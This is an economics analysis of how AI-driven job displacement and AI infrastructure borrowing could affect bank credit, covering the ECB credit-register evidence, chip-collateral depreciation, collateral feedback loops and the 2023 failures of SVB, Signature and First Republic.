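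Continuum Economics cites an IMF estimate that bank lending to private equity and private credit totaled $497 billion worldwide in mid-2025. This is a large sum but, as the firm says, not a major problem for global banking. The total doesn't show whether some banks have lent far more than their peers, and it excludes loans that banks made directly to software and outsourcing companies.

### How euro area banks have judged AI

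Banks usually keep their opinions of borrowers secret, but *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026), an ECB working paper published in October, examines them using a shared credit register called AnaCredit. Euro area banks must report every loan relationship above €25,000 to the register, and many include an estimate of each borrower's probability of default over the next year. Because several banks often lend to one company, the register shows how different banks judge the same borrower at the same time.

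The sample contains about 6.8 million quarterly observations of unlisted non-financial companies in Germany, France, Italy and Spain from 2021 to 2024. The researchers sorted industries by how much of their work AI could affect, using indices based mostly on occupations. They measured public attention to AI in each country through Google searches and Wikipedia views, which were flat until ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and rose sharply afterward. The table shows what happened when attention rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing in the data.

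| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Default risk in the most exposed quarter of industries, compared with others | About 5% lower |
| The same, where production uses relatively little labor | About 7% lower |
| The same, where production uses a lot of labor | About 3% lower |
| Default risk of a market leader, compared with the smallest firm in the same exposed market | About 8% higher |
| Credit the leader has drawn, same comparison | 3.8% lower |
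| Credit that banks have committed to the leader, same comparison | 2.4% lower |

Banks on average lowered their estimates of the probability that borrowers exposed to AI would default. The change was small, since a 5% reduction takes a default probability of 2% down to 1.9%. It came from banks revising their views of existing customers, not from companies moving to more lenient banks. Lenders with at least a tenth of their company loans in an industry cut their estimates for exposed borrowers by 11–16% more than other banks lending to the same company. A long relationship with the borrower made no difference.

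Market leaders improved too, but less than their smaller rivals. Leaders used to look much safer than other companies, and AI narrowed that advantage, perhaps because it lowers the cost of copying what a leader does. The chance that a leader's lending relationship would end in a given quarter also rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 7.1%, and the chance of a leader gaining a new lender fell by 0.6 points from 2.2%. Some leaders may have wanted less credit, but the register can't show whether they did.

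### Informed or complacent?

These companies' later repayment records are the best evidence that banks know something about their risk. In exposed markets, higher-ranked firms' usual advantage in avoiding arrears and payments more than 90 days late shrank by 0.5–0.7 percentage points, against a base rate of 8.2%. Banks had therefore adjusted in the right direction, although Buchetti and colleagues can't tell whether they foresaw the trouble or reacted to its first signs. The pattern remained after controlling for the default probabilities that banks had assigned, which suggests that banks had not adjusted those estimates enough.

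There is no such check on the overall optimism. The data end in 2024, when AI agents could do much less than they can now. When specialist banks disagreed with other lenders, the disagreement didn't predict which side was right.

A one-year estimate would also miss most stranding. The company with seven years of earnings left has almost no chance of defaulting this year, so a bank could correctly rate it as safe for the year and still miss the later danger. Banks that use these estimates to set their capital would need slightly less of it. For a company loan with a default probability of 2%, the 5% reduction lowers the requirement under the Basel formula by less than 2%, so if the reduction is a mistake, its effect is small so far.

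Optimism about companies could be fully justified even during a displacement shock. An insurer that replaces half its claims staff with cheaper AI may become a safer borrower. But the former staff are now riskier borrowers, and their mortgages may be at the same bank. A register of company loans records the insurer's improvement but not the added risk on those mortgages.

Shareholders, who lose money before a bank's other funders do, seem to have no settled view of how AI will affect banks. In *Good AI, bad for banks?* (2025), Kerbl, an economist at Austria's central bank, studied share prices from 2018 onward. Kerbl first used Nvidia's share price as a stand-in for AI progress, removing the influence of the general market and of bitcoin, since people also use Nvidia's chips to mine cryptocurrency. When Nvidia rose by 10%, European bank shares rose by about 0.2%. Large banks gained more,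 and the estimates implied a loss for European banks with less than about €35 billion in assets. US banks showed no clear effect. The results changed considerably when Kerbl added standard controls for company size and valuation.

Kerbl also asked a small panel of experts to name the biggest positive surprises in AI. They chose the releases of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 preview and DeepSeek-R1. The event study compared how bank shares moved over the 15 trading days after each release with how they were predicted to move given the rest of the market. Small European banks did worse than predicted after all four releases, and the combined result across the releases was significant at the 1% level on four of the days. For large European banks it reached that level on only one day, and for US banks there was no consistent effect.

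The event study covers only four events, and two of them are hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed and five days before the Swiss government arranged the rescue of Credit Suisse, so much else could have moved bank shares. The event study counts DeepSeek-R1 as good news for AI, but Kerbl's other method counts it as bad news because it made Nvidia's shares fall by about 17% in a day. Kerbl reads the results as a sign that markets are uncertain, but they are also consistent with investors expecting AI to cut banks' costs and raise their loan losses by similar amounts.

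### Loans that depend on chips

Lenders to data centers face nearly the opposite risk from lenders to software companies. They are most likely to lose money in an AI investment bust, when demand for renting the computers collapses. If AI succeeds in replacing office workers, demand for computing should be strong, so a fund that holds both kinds of loan may be partly hedged.

But chips can become stranded even when AI succeeds, because newer chips do the same work for less. Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips with a $70 million loan, which it repays in equal installments over five years. The depreciation rates in the table are invented.

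| End of year | Still owed | Chips' value if they lose 25% a year | Chips' value if they lose 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $56 million | $75 million | $55 million |
| 2 | $42 million | $56 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $28 million | $42 million | $17 million |
| 4 | $14 million | $32 million | $9 million |

The chips are always worth enough to cover the loan at the slower rate, but at the faster rate they are worth less than the loan after the first year, even though the borrower is paying it down quickly. If the borrower paid only interest and planned to refinance, the chips would be worth less than the loan by the end of the second year at either rate.

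Chipmakers often reduce this risk with a residual-value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the chips are worth less than a set amount on a set date. But used chips lose value fastest when demand for computing collapses, and the chipmaker's own sales would be collapsing at the same time. The guarantee therefore protects lenders better against one borrower's problems than against a general bust.

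The Federal Reserve first examined these arrangements closely in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, gives the main figures. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt's share of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies had risen from under 6% to about 31%. The Fed put the public debt outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion and said private deals made the total hard to measure.

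Seven large technology companies had also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay for capacity whether they use it or not. This $3 trillion is the most they could have to pay over many years, and they would get computing power for much of it, so it is a poor guide to likely losses. But it shows how much of the risk is missing from their reported debt. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that such opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

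The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) shows that this includes big technology firms and electric utilities as well as data-center developers and private credit funds. A loan to Microsoft carries a very different risk from a loan to a start-up that rents out chips. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold most of the weaker debt that the Fed describes. The ECB likewise found that euro area banks had little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but could suffer through their links with such investors.

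US mortgage debt is about twelve times as large as the public debt tied to advanced computing. According to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that the data-center buildout was not yet half as large as the housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP. Apollo is a large private lender and has an interest in calm markets. But John Williams, president of the New York Fed, also said in August that he was not very worried about the borrowing, because companies with high earnings were doing most of it.

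### Are nervous lenders safe lenders?

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, thinks an AI bust would probably not become another 2008. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026), he says the most reassuring fact is that everyone is worried. In 2006, many people thought house prices were too high, but few doubted the top-rated securities that banks had built out of mortgages and used as collateral for overnight loans. The panic came when those securities turned out to be unsafe. Without them, Furman argues, the housing bust would have caused a nasty fall in homebuilding but no financial crisis.

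Investors already charge for the risk that the weaker AI companies won't repay all their debts. CoreWeave borrows to buy Nvidia chips, which it rents out. Its bonds yield about 15%, and insurance against its default costs about 12% of the insured amount a year. For Oracle, which is borrowing to build data centers for OpenAI, the insurance costs about 3%, roughly four times as much as a year earlier.

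Furman's other argument, about leverage, is probably the stronger one. Before 2008, firms holding the risky assets had borrowed 30 to 40 times their own capital, much of it overnight, so if the assets lost about 3% of their value, that could wipe out the firms' capital. Many private credit funds now have about a dollar of debt for each dollar of equity. Their assets would have to lose about half their value before their lenders lost anything, and those lenders can't all demand immediate repayment.

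The first objection to this view is that chips lose value every year whatever happens to demand, so a lender that seizes four-year-old chips can't wait for a recovery. A house bought at the top of the 2006 market was still standing ten years later, and in many cities its price had recovered. Furman is reassured that the assets don't last much longer than the debts that pay for them. That does protect against a run, but the chips may wear out before the debt is repaid, and then lenders suffer permanent losses. High interest rates compensate lenders for this only if borrowers keep paying, and a company that must refinance at 15% is more likely to fail.

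The debt has also kept growing despite the nervousness. Furman notes that the five biggest spenders on AI invested about half of the cash their businesses generated in 2024 and 95% of it over the last four quarters, and that borrowing now pays for about a third of that investment, up from 9%. He calls the risks relatively small but growing, which seems right for an AI bust on the present figures. Fast-depreciating collateral makes large losses for investors more likely, but such losses would lead to a banking crisis only if combined with short-term borrowing or thin capital, and neither is yet widespread in the funds that hold this debt.

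Furman's reasoning is less reassuring about a displacement shock. If crises start with assets everybody thinks are safe, CoreWeave's bonds are unlikely to start one, but mortgages to borrowers with strong credit could. A software engineer with a credit score of 780 and a 20% down payment still gets one of the lowest mortgage rates on offer, and the rate doesn't depend on whether AI can do the engineer's job.

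## How falling collateral and bank losses reduce lending

Losses on homes, offices and businesses can reduce lending to other borrowers in two ways. A business may have less collateral to pledge, so even a healthy bank turns it down. Or a bank may have lost so much capital that it turns down borrowers with adequate collateral. New capital for the bank would help only in the second case.

### What a borrower can pledge

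The standard account of the first problem comes from Kiyotaki and Moore (1997), in *Credit Cycles*, a model in which farmers borrow against their land. A farmer can always walk away, and nobody else can grow the crop, so the lender can count only on the land. It therefore keeps the repayment within what the land will be worth when the loan comes due:

Loan × (1 + interest rate) ≤ expected value of the land at repayment

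At 5% interest, land that lenders expect to be worth $1 million next year supports a loan of up to $952,000. If they come to expect $800,000, the limit drops to $762,000. Because the limit depends on a future price, credit could tighten in a city with many offices as soon as lenders expect AI to empty them, before any building has sold for less.

In the model, a single bad harvest starts a slump. The farmers have already borrowed as much as they can, so they buy less land. The price of land falls until owners who don't depend on credit are willing to hold more. The farmers' remaining land is then worth less while their debts stay the same, so they cut back further. They also earn less in the following years because they have less land, and buyers who foresee this pay less for land today.

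Most of the fall in land prices happens because buyers expect prices to still be low a year later. At an interest rate of 5%, and with a moderate response from the other owners, a one-year fall of 1% in output lowers the price of land by about 1%. If buyers expected the price to be back to normal a year later, it would fall by only 0.05%.

The basic model exaggerates the effect because its farmers have borrowed about 95% of the value of their land, so a 1% fall in the price of land cuts their net worth by 21%. A company that has borrowed 60% of its building's value would lose 2.5% of its stake in the building if the building's price also fell by 1%.

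Kiyotaki and Moore also consider several industries that use the same land. When borrowers have a lot of debt, the fall in land prices does far more damage than the original shock, and it also hurts industries that the shock didn't hit directly. For example, if an insurer gives up half its floors because of AI, the building of the dental practice next door loses value too, even if AI never threatens the practice itself.

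### When credit gets more expensive

Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist described a milder version, the financial accelerator, in which lenders charge more for credit instead of refusing it. Borrowing costs more than using one's own money, and the gap widens when borrowers have less of their own money at stake.

Suppose a company has $10 million of assets and $6 million of debt. If the assets lose a fifth of their value, the owners' stake halves, from $4 million to $2 million. When the loan comes up for renewal, the lender asks for 10% interest instead of 8%, which costs the company another $120,000 a year. At the higher rate, it is no longer worth borrowing to buy a machine that would earn 9%. If enough companies cancel investments like this, incomes and asset prices fall, and borrowers' stakes shrink again.

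Christensen and Dib (2008), in *The financial accelerator in an estimated New Keynesian model*, found that a model with a financial accelerator fit US data better than one without it. But they judged that the accelerator contributed fairly little to swings in output. Their data ended before the 2008 crisis, when the accelerator was probably at its strongest.

### When Japanese land lost half its value

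Land prices in Japan fell by almost half between March 1990 and the end of 1993. Banks there rarely lent without collateral, and land backed 70% of secured loans. *Collateral, Debt Capacity, and Corporate Investment* (Gan, 2007) used the crash to study 847 listed manufacturers. Companies that owned more land in 1989 lost more collateral, and their landholdings that year should have had little to do with their opportunities five years later.

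For every 10% fall in land prices, the average company's yearly investment fell by 0.8% of its capital stock. This was a large effect, since the median company's yearly investment was only 9% of its capital stock.

Gan also used records of which banks lent to which companies to compare how the same bank treated different customers. Compared with a typical company with median landholdings, an otherwise similar company with more land than three-quarters of the sample had long-term borrowing growth about 6 percentage points lower and was slightly less likely to keep the bank as a lender.

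These results held after Gan accounted for the condition of each company's main lender, which also affected investment. Falling collateral and bank losses therefore each separately reduced investment in Japan. Gan warns against applying the exact figures elsewhere because the crash was so extreme.

### Six disputed cents

*The Collateral Channel* (Chaney, Sraer and Thesmar, 2012) compared US public companies that owned real estate with those that didn't as local property prices changed between 1993 and 2007. An extra $1 of real estate value was associated with about $0.06 more investment, and the effect was roughly twice as large at companies likely to have trouble borrowing, such as small ones. Companies also borrowed more as their property gained value. If the effect is the same in reverse, a company whose building loses $10 million in value would invest about $600,000 less a year.

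In *Ratios of Changes*, Welch (2020) argued that the six-cent estimate came from the researchers' decision to divide both investment and real estate by each company's property, plant and equipment. When that denominator shrinks, both ratios rise, even if investment and real estate are unrelated. Welch replaced the value of real estate with the number 1 and still found a strong link with investment.

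Welch then calculated the dollar changes before dividing them by the company's size. The summary *Did Real-Estate Collateral Drive Corporate Investment??* reports that the estimate fell from +0.074, the figure in Chaney and colleagues' simplest test, to −0.102. Chaney and colleagues replied by adding a control for the denominator, which left a smaller but still clear effect. According to Welch, adding this control also produces an apparent effect in simulated data that contain none.

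Welch's criticism seems strong enough to make the six-cent estimate unreliable. It weakens the Japanese evidence less. Gan's investment test also divides land and investment by capital, so it may be worth rechecking, but the lending test compares each company's loans with its own earlier loans.

*Real Estate Collateral Value and Investment* found no sign of the effect among companies in China, where borrowers short of funds seem able to get loans without collateral by convincing lenders that they will repay.

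### Small businesses that borrow against a house

Small-business owners often borrow against their homes. Suppose an owner has a $400,000 house with a $200,000 mortgage, and a lender allows total debt of up to 80% of the house's value. The owner can borrow another $120,000. If the house loses a fifth of its value, the owner can borrow only $56,000.

In *House Prices, Collateral and Self-Employment*, Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2013) studied the US housing boom of 2002–07. To separate the effect of house prices from that of a strong local economy, they used differences in how hard it is to build in each area. Where prices rose more for this reason, employment grew faster at workplaces with fewer than ten people, but not at large ones. The pattern was strongest in industries that need little money to start a business, where borrowing against a home can cover much of the cost. It also held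 for manufacturers that ship their goods far away, so increased spending by local people who felt richer can't be the whole explanation.

By one rough estimate, borrowing against homes accounted for 10–25% of employment growth before the crisis, compared with about 40% for stronger consumer demand. The method used couldn't estimate the effect in the bust because it depends on whether extra demand raises prices or leads to more building, and houses already built remain when demand falls.

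*House Prices, Home Equity, and Entrepreneurship*, by Kerr, Kerr and Nanda, finds a smaller role for collateral. It uses a 1998 reform that first allowed home equity lending in Texas. Many businesses start when house prices rise, but mostly in construction and real estate. Collateral explained a tenth or less of the new businesses associated with rising prices. The two studies measure different outcomes, jobs and new companies, but together they suggest that collateral matters less than a simple comparison of booming and stagnant cities would imply.

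Even a modest effect would come at a bad time in a displacement shock. Starting a business is one way for laid-off professionals to earn a living again, but falling house prices would make it harder to finance one.

### Debt that depends on earnings

Large US companies borrow mostly against their profits. *Anatomy of Corporate Borrowing Constraints* (Lian and Ma, 2021) found that about 80% of the debt of US nonfinancial companies, by value, is backed mainly by cash flow and about 20% by specific assets. Lenders commonly cap cash-flow debt at a multiple of yearly earnings. A fall in property prices doesn't change such a limit, so Japan's experience is a poor guide to how a property slump would affect large US companies.

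An AI shock could lower a company's borrowing limit directly by reducing its earnings, even if the company owns no real estate. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year, owes $180 million and is allowed to owe up to four times its earnings, or $200 million. If customers start using AI instead and earnings fall to $40 million, the limit drops to $160 million, and the company is $20 million over it. If lenders also lose confidence and will refinance only three times earnings, the company has to find $60 million.

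AI would raise the borrowing limit for companies whose profits it increases, so total corporate credit might hold up while credit to households, landlords and small businesses shrinks.

### When the bank is short of capital

A bank with $100 of risk-weighted assets and $8 of capital has a capital ratio of 8%, the Basel minimum for total capital. If it writes off a $1 loan, the remaining $7 of capital supports only $87.50 of assets at that ratio. The bank has to shrink by $12.50, or 12.5 times its loss, unless it raises new capital. The write-off accounts for $1 of this, and the bank has to cut the other $11.50 from loans that borrowers may be repaying on time.

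The table shows what happens to three banks that each have $100 of risk-weighted assets and lose $3.

| Capital before the loss | Capital after | Most assets it can support at 8% | Further cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $5 | $62.50 | $34.50 |
| $10 | $7 | $87.50 | $9.50 |
| $12 | $9 | $112.50 | None |

The bank that starts with $12 could even lend more. The local bank described earlier, with $80 million of capital and a ratio of 11.6%, could lose about $27 million on its business and office loans before its ratio fell to 8%.

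Banks often cut lending before they have to. The rules limit dividends when a bank's capital falls into its required buffer, and managers who want to avoid those limits may treat the top of the buffer as the minimum.

Risk weights also influence which borrowers lose credit. To reduce its risk-weighted assets by $12.50, a bank can cut $12.50 of business loans weighted at 100%, or almost $36 of home loans weighted at 35%. Business loans also tend to come up for renewal sooner. Business borrowers, such as a restaurant that wants to open a second branch or a builder with a credit line, are therefore likely to face tighter credit first.

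It is hard to show that a bank's weakness caused a fall in lending, because weak banks usually have weak customers. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren avoided this problem in *Collateral Damage* (2000) by studying Japanese banks in the United States. These banks had lost money on property and shares in Japan, for reasons unrelated to demand for buildings in California or New York. They still cut their US real estate lending, and construction fell in the places that had depended on them. American lenders didn't fully replace the missing credit.

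An AI shock could spread in the same way. A national bank with large losses in Seattle and Boston might lend less to a farm-equipment dealer in Iowa.

Total lending can hide declines in particular sectors. In Japan, it didn't fall until the mid-1990s, but according to Gan, lending to manufacturers began to fall as soon as the bubble burst. Meanwhile, loans to real estate companies kept growing until 1998. Other researchers blamed this growth on "evergreening", in which a bank keeps lending to a failing customer to avoid recording a loss, leaving less money for other borrowers.

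The evidence from the United States in 2007–09 is less alarming. Michael Greenstone, Alexandre Mas and Hoai-Luu Nguyen (2020) found that small businesses struggled to replace lenders that had pulled back, but estimated that the resulting job losses were small compared with total job losses in the recession.

### Adding up the rounds

Less credit means fewer buyers for houses and buildings, so prices fall again, and both problems get worse. If each fall in prices causes a further fall g times as large, the rounds add up to:

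Total fall = first fall × (1 + g + g² + …) = first fall ÷ (1 − g)

At g = 0.3, the total fall is 1.4 times the first fall, and at g = 0.6, 2.5 times. At g = 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and prices keep falling until something outside the loop stops them, such as a government or buyers who pay in cash.

The table combines the two problems, using invented figures. It starts with a 10% fall in property prices, which is assumed to reduce credit by 4% by weakening borrowers' collateral. Each 1% of lost credit is then assumed to lower prices by 0.25%.

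| Banks' capital | Credit lost through banks | Total credit lost | Next fall in prices | g | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large buffers | 0% | 4% | 1% | 0.1 | 11% |
| Thin buffers | 8% | 12% | 3% | 0.3 | 14% |
| No buffers | 20% | 24% | 6% | 0.6 | 25% |

Borrowers are in the same position in all three rows. With no buffers, the banks turn a 10% fall into a 25% one.

The formula assumes that g is the same in every round, but g would probably rise as losses used up the banks' buffers. An initial fall of 20% would grow to about 22% if the buffers lasted, and to as much as 50% if they ran out at once. Doubling the shock could therefore far more than double the damage.

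The formula applies only to an estimate of the first fall in values, before any feedback. Feler and Senses measured how far home values fell behind over ten years in areas exposed to imports, so their estimate already includes the later rounds of feedback within those areas. Applying the formula to it would count that feedback twice.

### How large is the feedback?

Nobody has measured g for a national slump caused by lost office jobs. The basic model of Kiyotaki and Moore implies a value of about 0.95 at 5% interest, again assuming a middling response from the other owners. The farmers' eventual cut in landholdings is then 22 times what it would be without the feedback. The multiple is so high because every farmer in the model has borrowed to the limit and none can raise money by selling shares.

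The studies of Chinese imports suggest a much lower number. In the formula, the later rounds make up a share g of the total. Xu and colleagues estimated that falling house prices accounted for 20–31% of the manufacturing jobs lost to imports, which would put g at roughly 0.2 to 0.3. This is only a rough guide to g, because their estimate covers jobs, includes the effects of lower household spending, and compares areas within a country whose banks were mostly healthy at the time.

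Feedback into property prices also depends on what borrowers do with the money. LaPoint (2020) studied Japanese reforms of the early 1980s that relaxed limits on the height and size of buildings. Companies in the areas with the tightest limits gained the most. They issued more debt and invested more in real estate, which amplified the initial rise in property values. But if a company borrows against its offices to pay for software or computing power, a fall in the offices' value mostly reduces its spending on those things and has less effect on property prices. So g may be lower for American offices now than it was for Japanese land in the 1980s.

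Japanese land prices add a little support for the theory. *Collateral Constraints and Land Price Dynamics* (Kunieda and Kuwahara, 2026) found that land prices in Tokyo, Osaka and Hyogo depend on prices in the previous two periods, as the model predicts when borrowers are at their borrowing limit. Prices could also follow this pattern for other reasons, such as buyers expecting recent trends to continue.

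A value of 0.2 to 0.4 seems a reasonable guess for the United States while banks are well capitalized. The true value could more easily be higher than lower, since the studies with the lowest estimates cover periods when lenders were healthy.

### What weakens the feedback

When a bank is short of capital, a stronger bank or a private credit fund may take over its good customers, though this takes longer for a small business that only its old bank knows well. New lenders also want collateral or earnings, so they can do little for a borrower who has lost both. Buyers who don't need credit can limit the fall in collateral prices. In Kiyotaki and Moore's model, land prices fall less when such buyers buy much more land in response to a lower price, but they use it less productively, so output still drops.

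New equity has the greatest effect per dollar. At an 8% capital ratio, each dollar a bank raises can spare it from cutting up to $12.50 of risk-weighted assets. In October 2008, the US Treasury committed $125 billion to nine large banks, enough to support almost $1.6 trillion of these assets at that ratio. Private shareholders are often reluctant to invest during a crisis because part of the benefit goes to the bank's creditors, whose claims become safer. A bank can also cut its dividend, which is quicker but provides less capital.

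Central bank loans can't replace lost capital, but they weaken the feedback by helping banks avoid selling assets at a discount. Interest rate cuts also help by supporting property prices, if inflation is low enough for central banks to make them.

Reducing what borrowers owe can also weaken the loop. In Kiyotaki and Moore's model, writing off just 0.05% of the farmers' debt would offset a 1% fall in a year's output, because their debts are about 21 times their yearly income from selling crops. Real borrowers owe far less relative to their income, so they would need much more relief. Their lenders would also have to record the loss right away, and a bank with a thin capital buffer might then have to cut lending to other customers by 12.5 times the loss.

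## What the 2023 US bank failures show about concentration and runs

Bad loans usually take years to use up a bank's capital, but a run can close a bank within days. In the spring of 2023, runs brought down three large US banks even though few of their borrowers had stopped paying. The table compares the three banks using balance sheets from the end of 2022. The figures for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) come from the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. The Signature Bank figures come from a review by the FDIC (2023), the federal agency that insures deposits up to $250,000, and the First Republic Bank figures come from a separate FDIC review.

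| | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $209 billion | $110 billion | $213 billion |
| Main assets | Long-term government-backed bonds | Loans to property owners, companies and investment funds | Mortgages to wealthy households |
| Main depositors | Start-ups and their investors | Mid-sized companies and crypto firms | Wealthy households and their businesses |
| Uninsured share of deposits | 94% | 90% | 68% |
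| Speed of the run | Over $40 billion in a day | Requests for 20% of deposits in a day | About $65 billion in two business days |

### Silicon Valley Bank

Start-ups keep their investors' money in the bank until they spend it. During the venture capital boom, SVB's deposits grew so fast that the company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into mortgage bonds that government agencies issue or guarantee. These bonds carry almost no risk of default, but they pay a fixed rate for many years, so their price falls when new bonds pay more. The approximate rule is:

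Percentage change in price = −duration × change in yield

Duration measures how long, on average, the investor waits to be paid. It was 6.2 years for the bonds SVB planned to hold to maturity. On $100 billion of such bonds, a 2.5-percentage-point rise in yields causes a loss of about $15.5 billion. SVB's actual loss on these bonds exceeded $15 billion by the end of 2022, according to MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), while its tangible common equity, a strict measure of shareholders' money, was only $11.8 billion.

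The bank's capital ratio reflected almost none of this. Accounting rules let a bank value bonds at their original cost if it intends to hold them to maturity. SVB had also chosen to exclude paper losses on its other bonds from its regulatory capital, as the Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) explains. It therefore reported a CET1 ratio of 12%, above the 10% average for similar banks. Its managers had removed hedges that would have paid out when rates rose. When the bank's models showed too much interest rate risk in April 2022, they changed the assumptions about how long depositors would stay.

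On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. California's regulator closed SVB on the morning of March 10. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

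### Signature and First Republic

At Signature, about 60 clients with more than $250 million each held around 40% of all deposits. Crypto companies held more than a quarter of deposits at the end of 2021. After crypto prices crashed in 2022, deposits fell by $17.6 billion, and because Signature kept lending, its cash shrank from almost $30 billion to $6 billion.

As late as noon on Friday, March 10, the day SVB closed, Signature's president dismissed examiners' worries about uninsured deposits. The run on Signature began that afternoon. By Sunday, customers had requested up to $7.9 billion of payments for the next morning, and the FDIC estimated that the bank had at best $3 billion available. Signature tried to borrow from the New York Fed against its loans to investment funds, but many of the loans were ineligible because the funds had foreign partners. New York's regulator closed the bank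 that evening.

First Republic had lost only a net 0.08% of everything it had lent since 1985. But many of its mortgages had low fixed rates, and by the end of 2022 its loans were worth $22 billion less than their value in its accounts. In December, the bank used its own model to estimate that a further two-point rise in rates would leave its assets worth less than its debts. Managers and directors had discussed milder warnings in the summer and autumn, and had decided only to keep monitoring the risk.

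On March 9, First Republic gained deposits, probably in part from customers fleeing SVB. It lost about $25 billion the next day and $40 billion on the following Monday. Eleven big banks then deposited $30 billion to show their confidence, which slowed the run for a month. Withdrawals picked up again after First Republic published its quarterly results on April 24. Regulators downgraded the bank four days later, so it could no longer borrow more from the Fed. It closed on May 1, and JPMorgan Chase took over all its deposits and most of its assets. The FDIC recorded a loss of $15.6 billion.

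The government had announced its main response on March 12. It guaranteed every deposit at SVB and Signature, including the uninsured ones. The Fed also created the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year against government-backed bonds at their full face value. A bank with a $100 bond that would sell for only $80 could borrow $100 against it instead of selling it, but First Republic couldn't use its mortgages this way because they didn't qualify.

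### Why paper losses and runs reinforce each other

If depositors stay, a bank can hold its bonds until they pay in full. If enough depositors leave, it has to sell at today's price. The local bank described earlier has $920 million of deposits, $100 million of cash and government bonds, and $80 million of capital. If it can sell its other assets only at a discount d, the withdrawals that would use up its capital are:

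Breaking point = cash and bonds + capital × (1 − d) ÷ d

The table shows this breaking point as a share of deposits. In the right-hand column, bad loans have already cost the bank half its capital.

| Discount on assets sold | Capital of $80 million | Capital of $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No run is large enough | 93% |
| 10% | 89% | 50% |
| 20% | 46% | 28% |
| 30% | 31% | 21% |

When fewer withdrawals are enough to break a bank, a depositor who expects others to withdraw has more reason to join them. These withdrawals force the bank to sell assets, which turns paper losses into real ones. Bad loans increase this risk even if they are too small to ruin the bank by themselves.

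A run also destroys the value of deposits to the bank, as Drechsler, Savov, Schnabl and Wang (2023) explain in *Deposit Franchise Runs*. Banks usually pay depositors less than market interest rates. If the market rate is 5%, a bank that pays 2% on deposits and spends another 1% on branches and staff saves 2% a year compared with borrowing in the market. On $920 million of deposits, that is about $18 million. If the market rate were 1%, the bank might save nothing. Higher rates therefore make a bank's bonds less valuable but its deposits more valuable, and the two effects can roughly cancel out. But the bank keeps the gain on its deposits only if depositors stay. In the paper's model, a bank with many uninsured deposits can suffer a run even if it could sell every asset at its full market price.

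To estimate how many other banks were in danger, Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2023), in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, repriced each bank's loans and securities from early 2022 using market indexes for similar assets. They found that US bank assets were worth about $2 trillion less than the banks' accounts showed, an average fall of 10%. About a tenth of banks had larger unrecognized losses than SVB, and about a tenth had less capital. SVB stood out for its funding, since only 1% of banks relied more on uninsured deposits.

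They calculated that if half of all uninsured depositors withdrew, almost 190 banks would be left with too little to cover their insured deposits. This measures exposure rather than forecasting failures, and only five US banks failed in 2023. The calculation leaves out the gain on deposits that Drechsler and colleagues describe, and the government's guarantees made such a large withdrawal less likely.

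### Who ran

In *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, the FDIC (2026) used individual transaction records to follow the three runs day by day. SVB and Signature each lost half their deposits in three business days, and First Republic lost just under half, according to Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*. Fully insured depositors generally stayed, as Banking Dive reports, and the largest depositors were more likely to leave than other uninsured depositors.

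Large depositors also drove runs at banks that survived. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used data on payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Many others with similar weaknesses did not, which suggests that a run depends partly on whether depositors expect one. The surviving banks mostly borrowed to replace the withdrawn deposits and then raised their deposit rates, instead of selling securities.

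Social media probably helped depositors coordinate. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) measured how much Twitter users had discussed each bank before the crisis. Banks with more discussion lost more of their stock market value during the run, even compared with banks that had similar bond losses and uninsured deposits. During the crisis, negative tweets came just before falls in share prices, especially when the users posting them belonged to the start-up community. The study could not observe withdrawals after each tweet, so it can't show how many depositors left because of what they read.

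In a displacement shock, laid-off employees would be unlikely to start a run, because most have less than the insured limit of $250,000 in the bank. They would draw down their savings gradually. Sudden withdrawals would come from wealthy households and from companies that keep their payroll money at the bank.

### What could happen again with AI

More than half of SVB's deposits came from companies backed by venture capital. When this funding became scarce in 2022, the companies raised less money but kept spending, so the bank was losing deposits months before the run. A bank in a city of insurers and software companies could have the same problem if AI took over much of those companies' work. Displaced workers would live on their savings, and struggling companies would run down their cash. Some workers and companies would also miss loan payments, so the same shock would reduce both the bank's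 funding and its capital.

First Republic's customers were well-paid professionals with large mortgages in coastal cities, much like the households that Citrini and Chen worry about. The bank's tiny loan losses are weak evidence of how such mortgages would perform in a displacement shock, because few of these borrowers had ever permanently lost their earning power.

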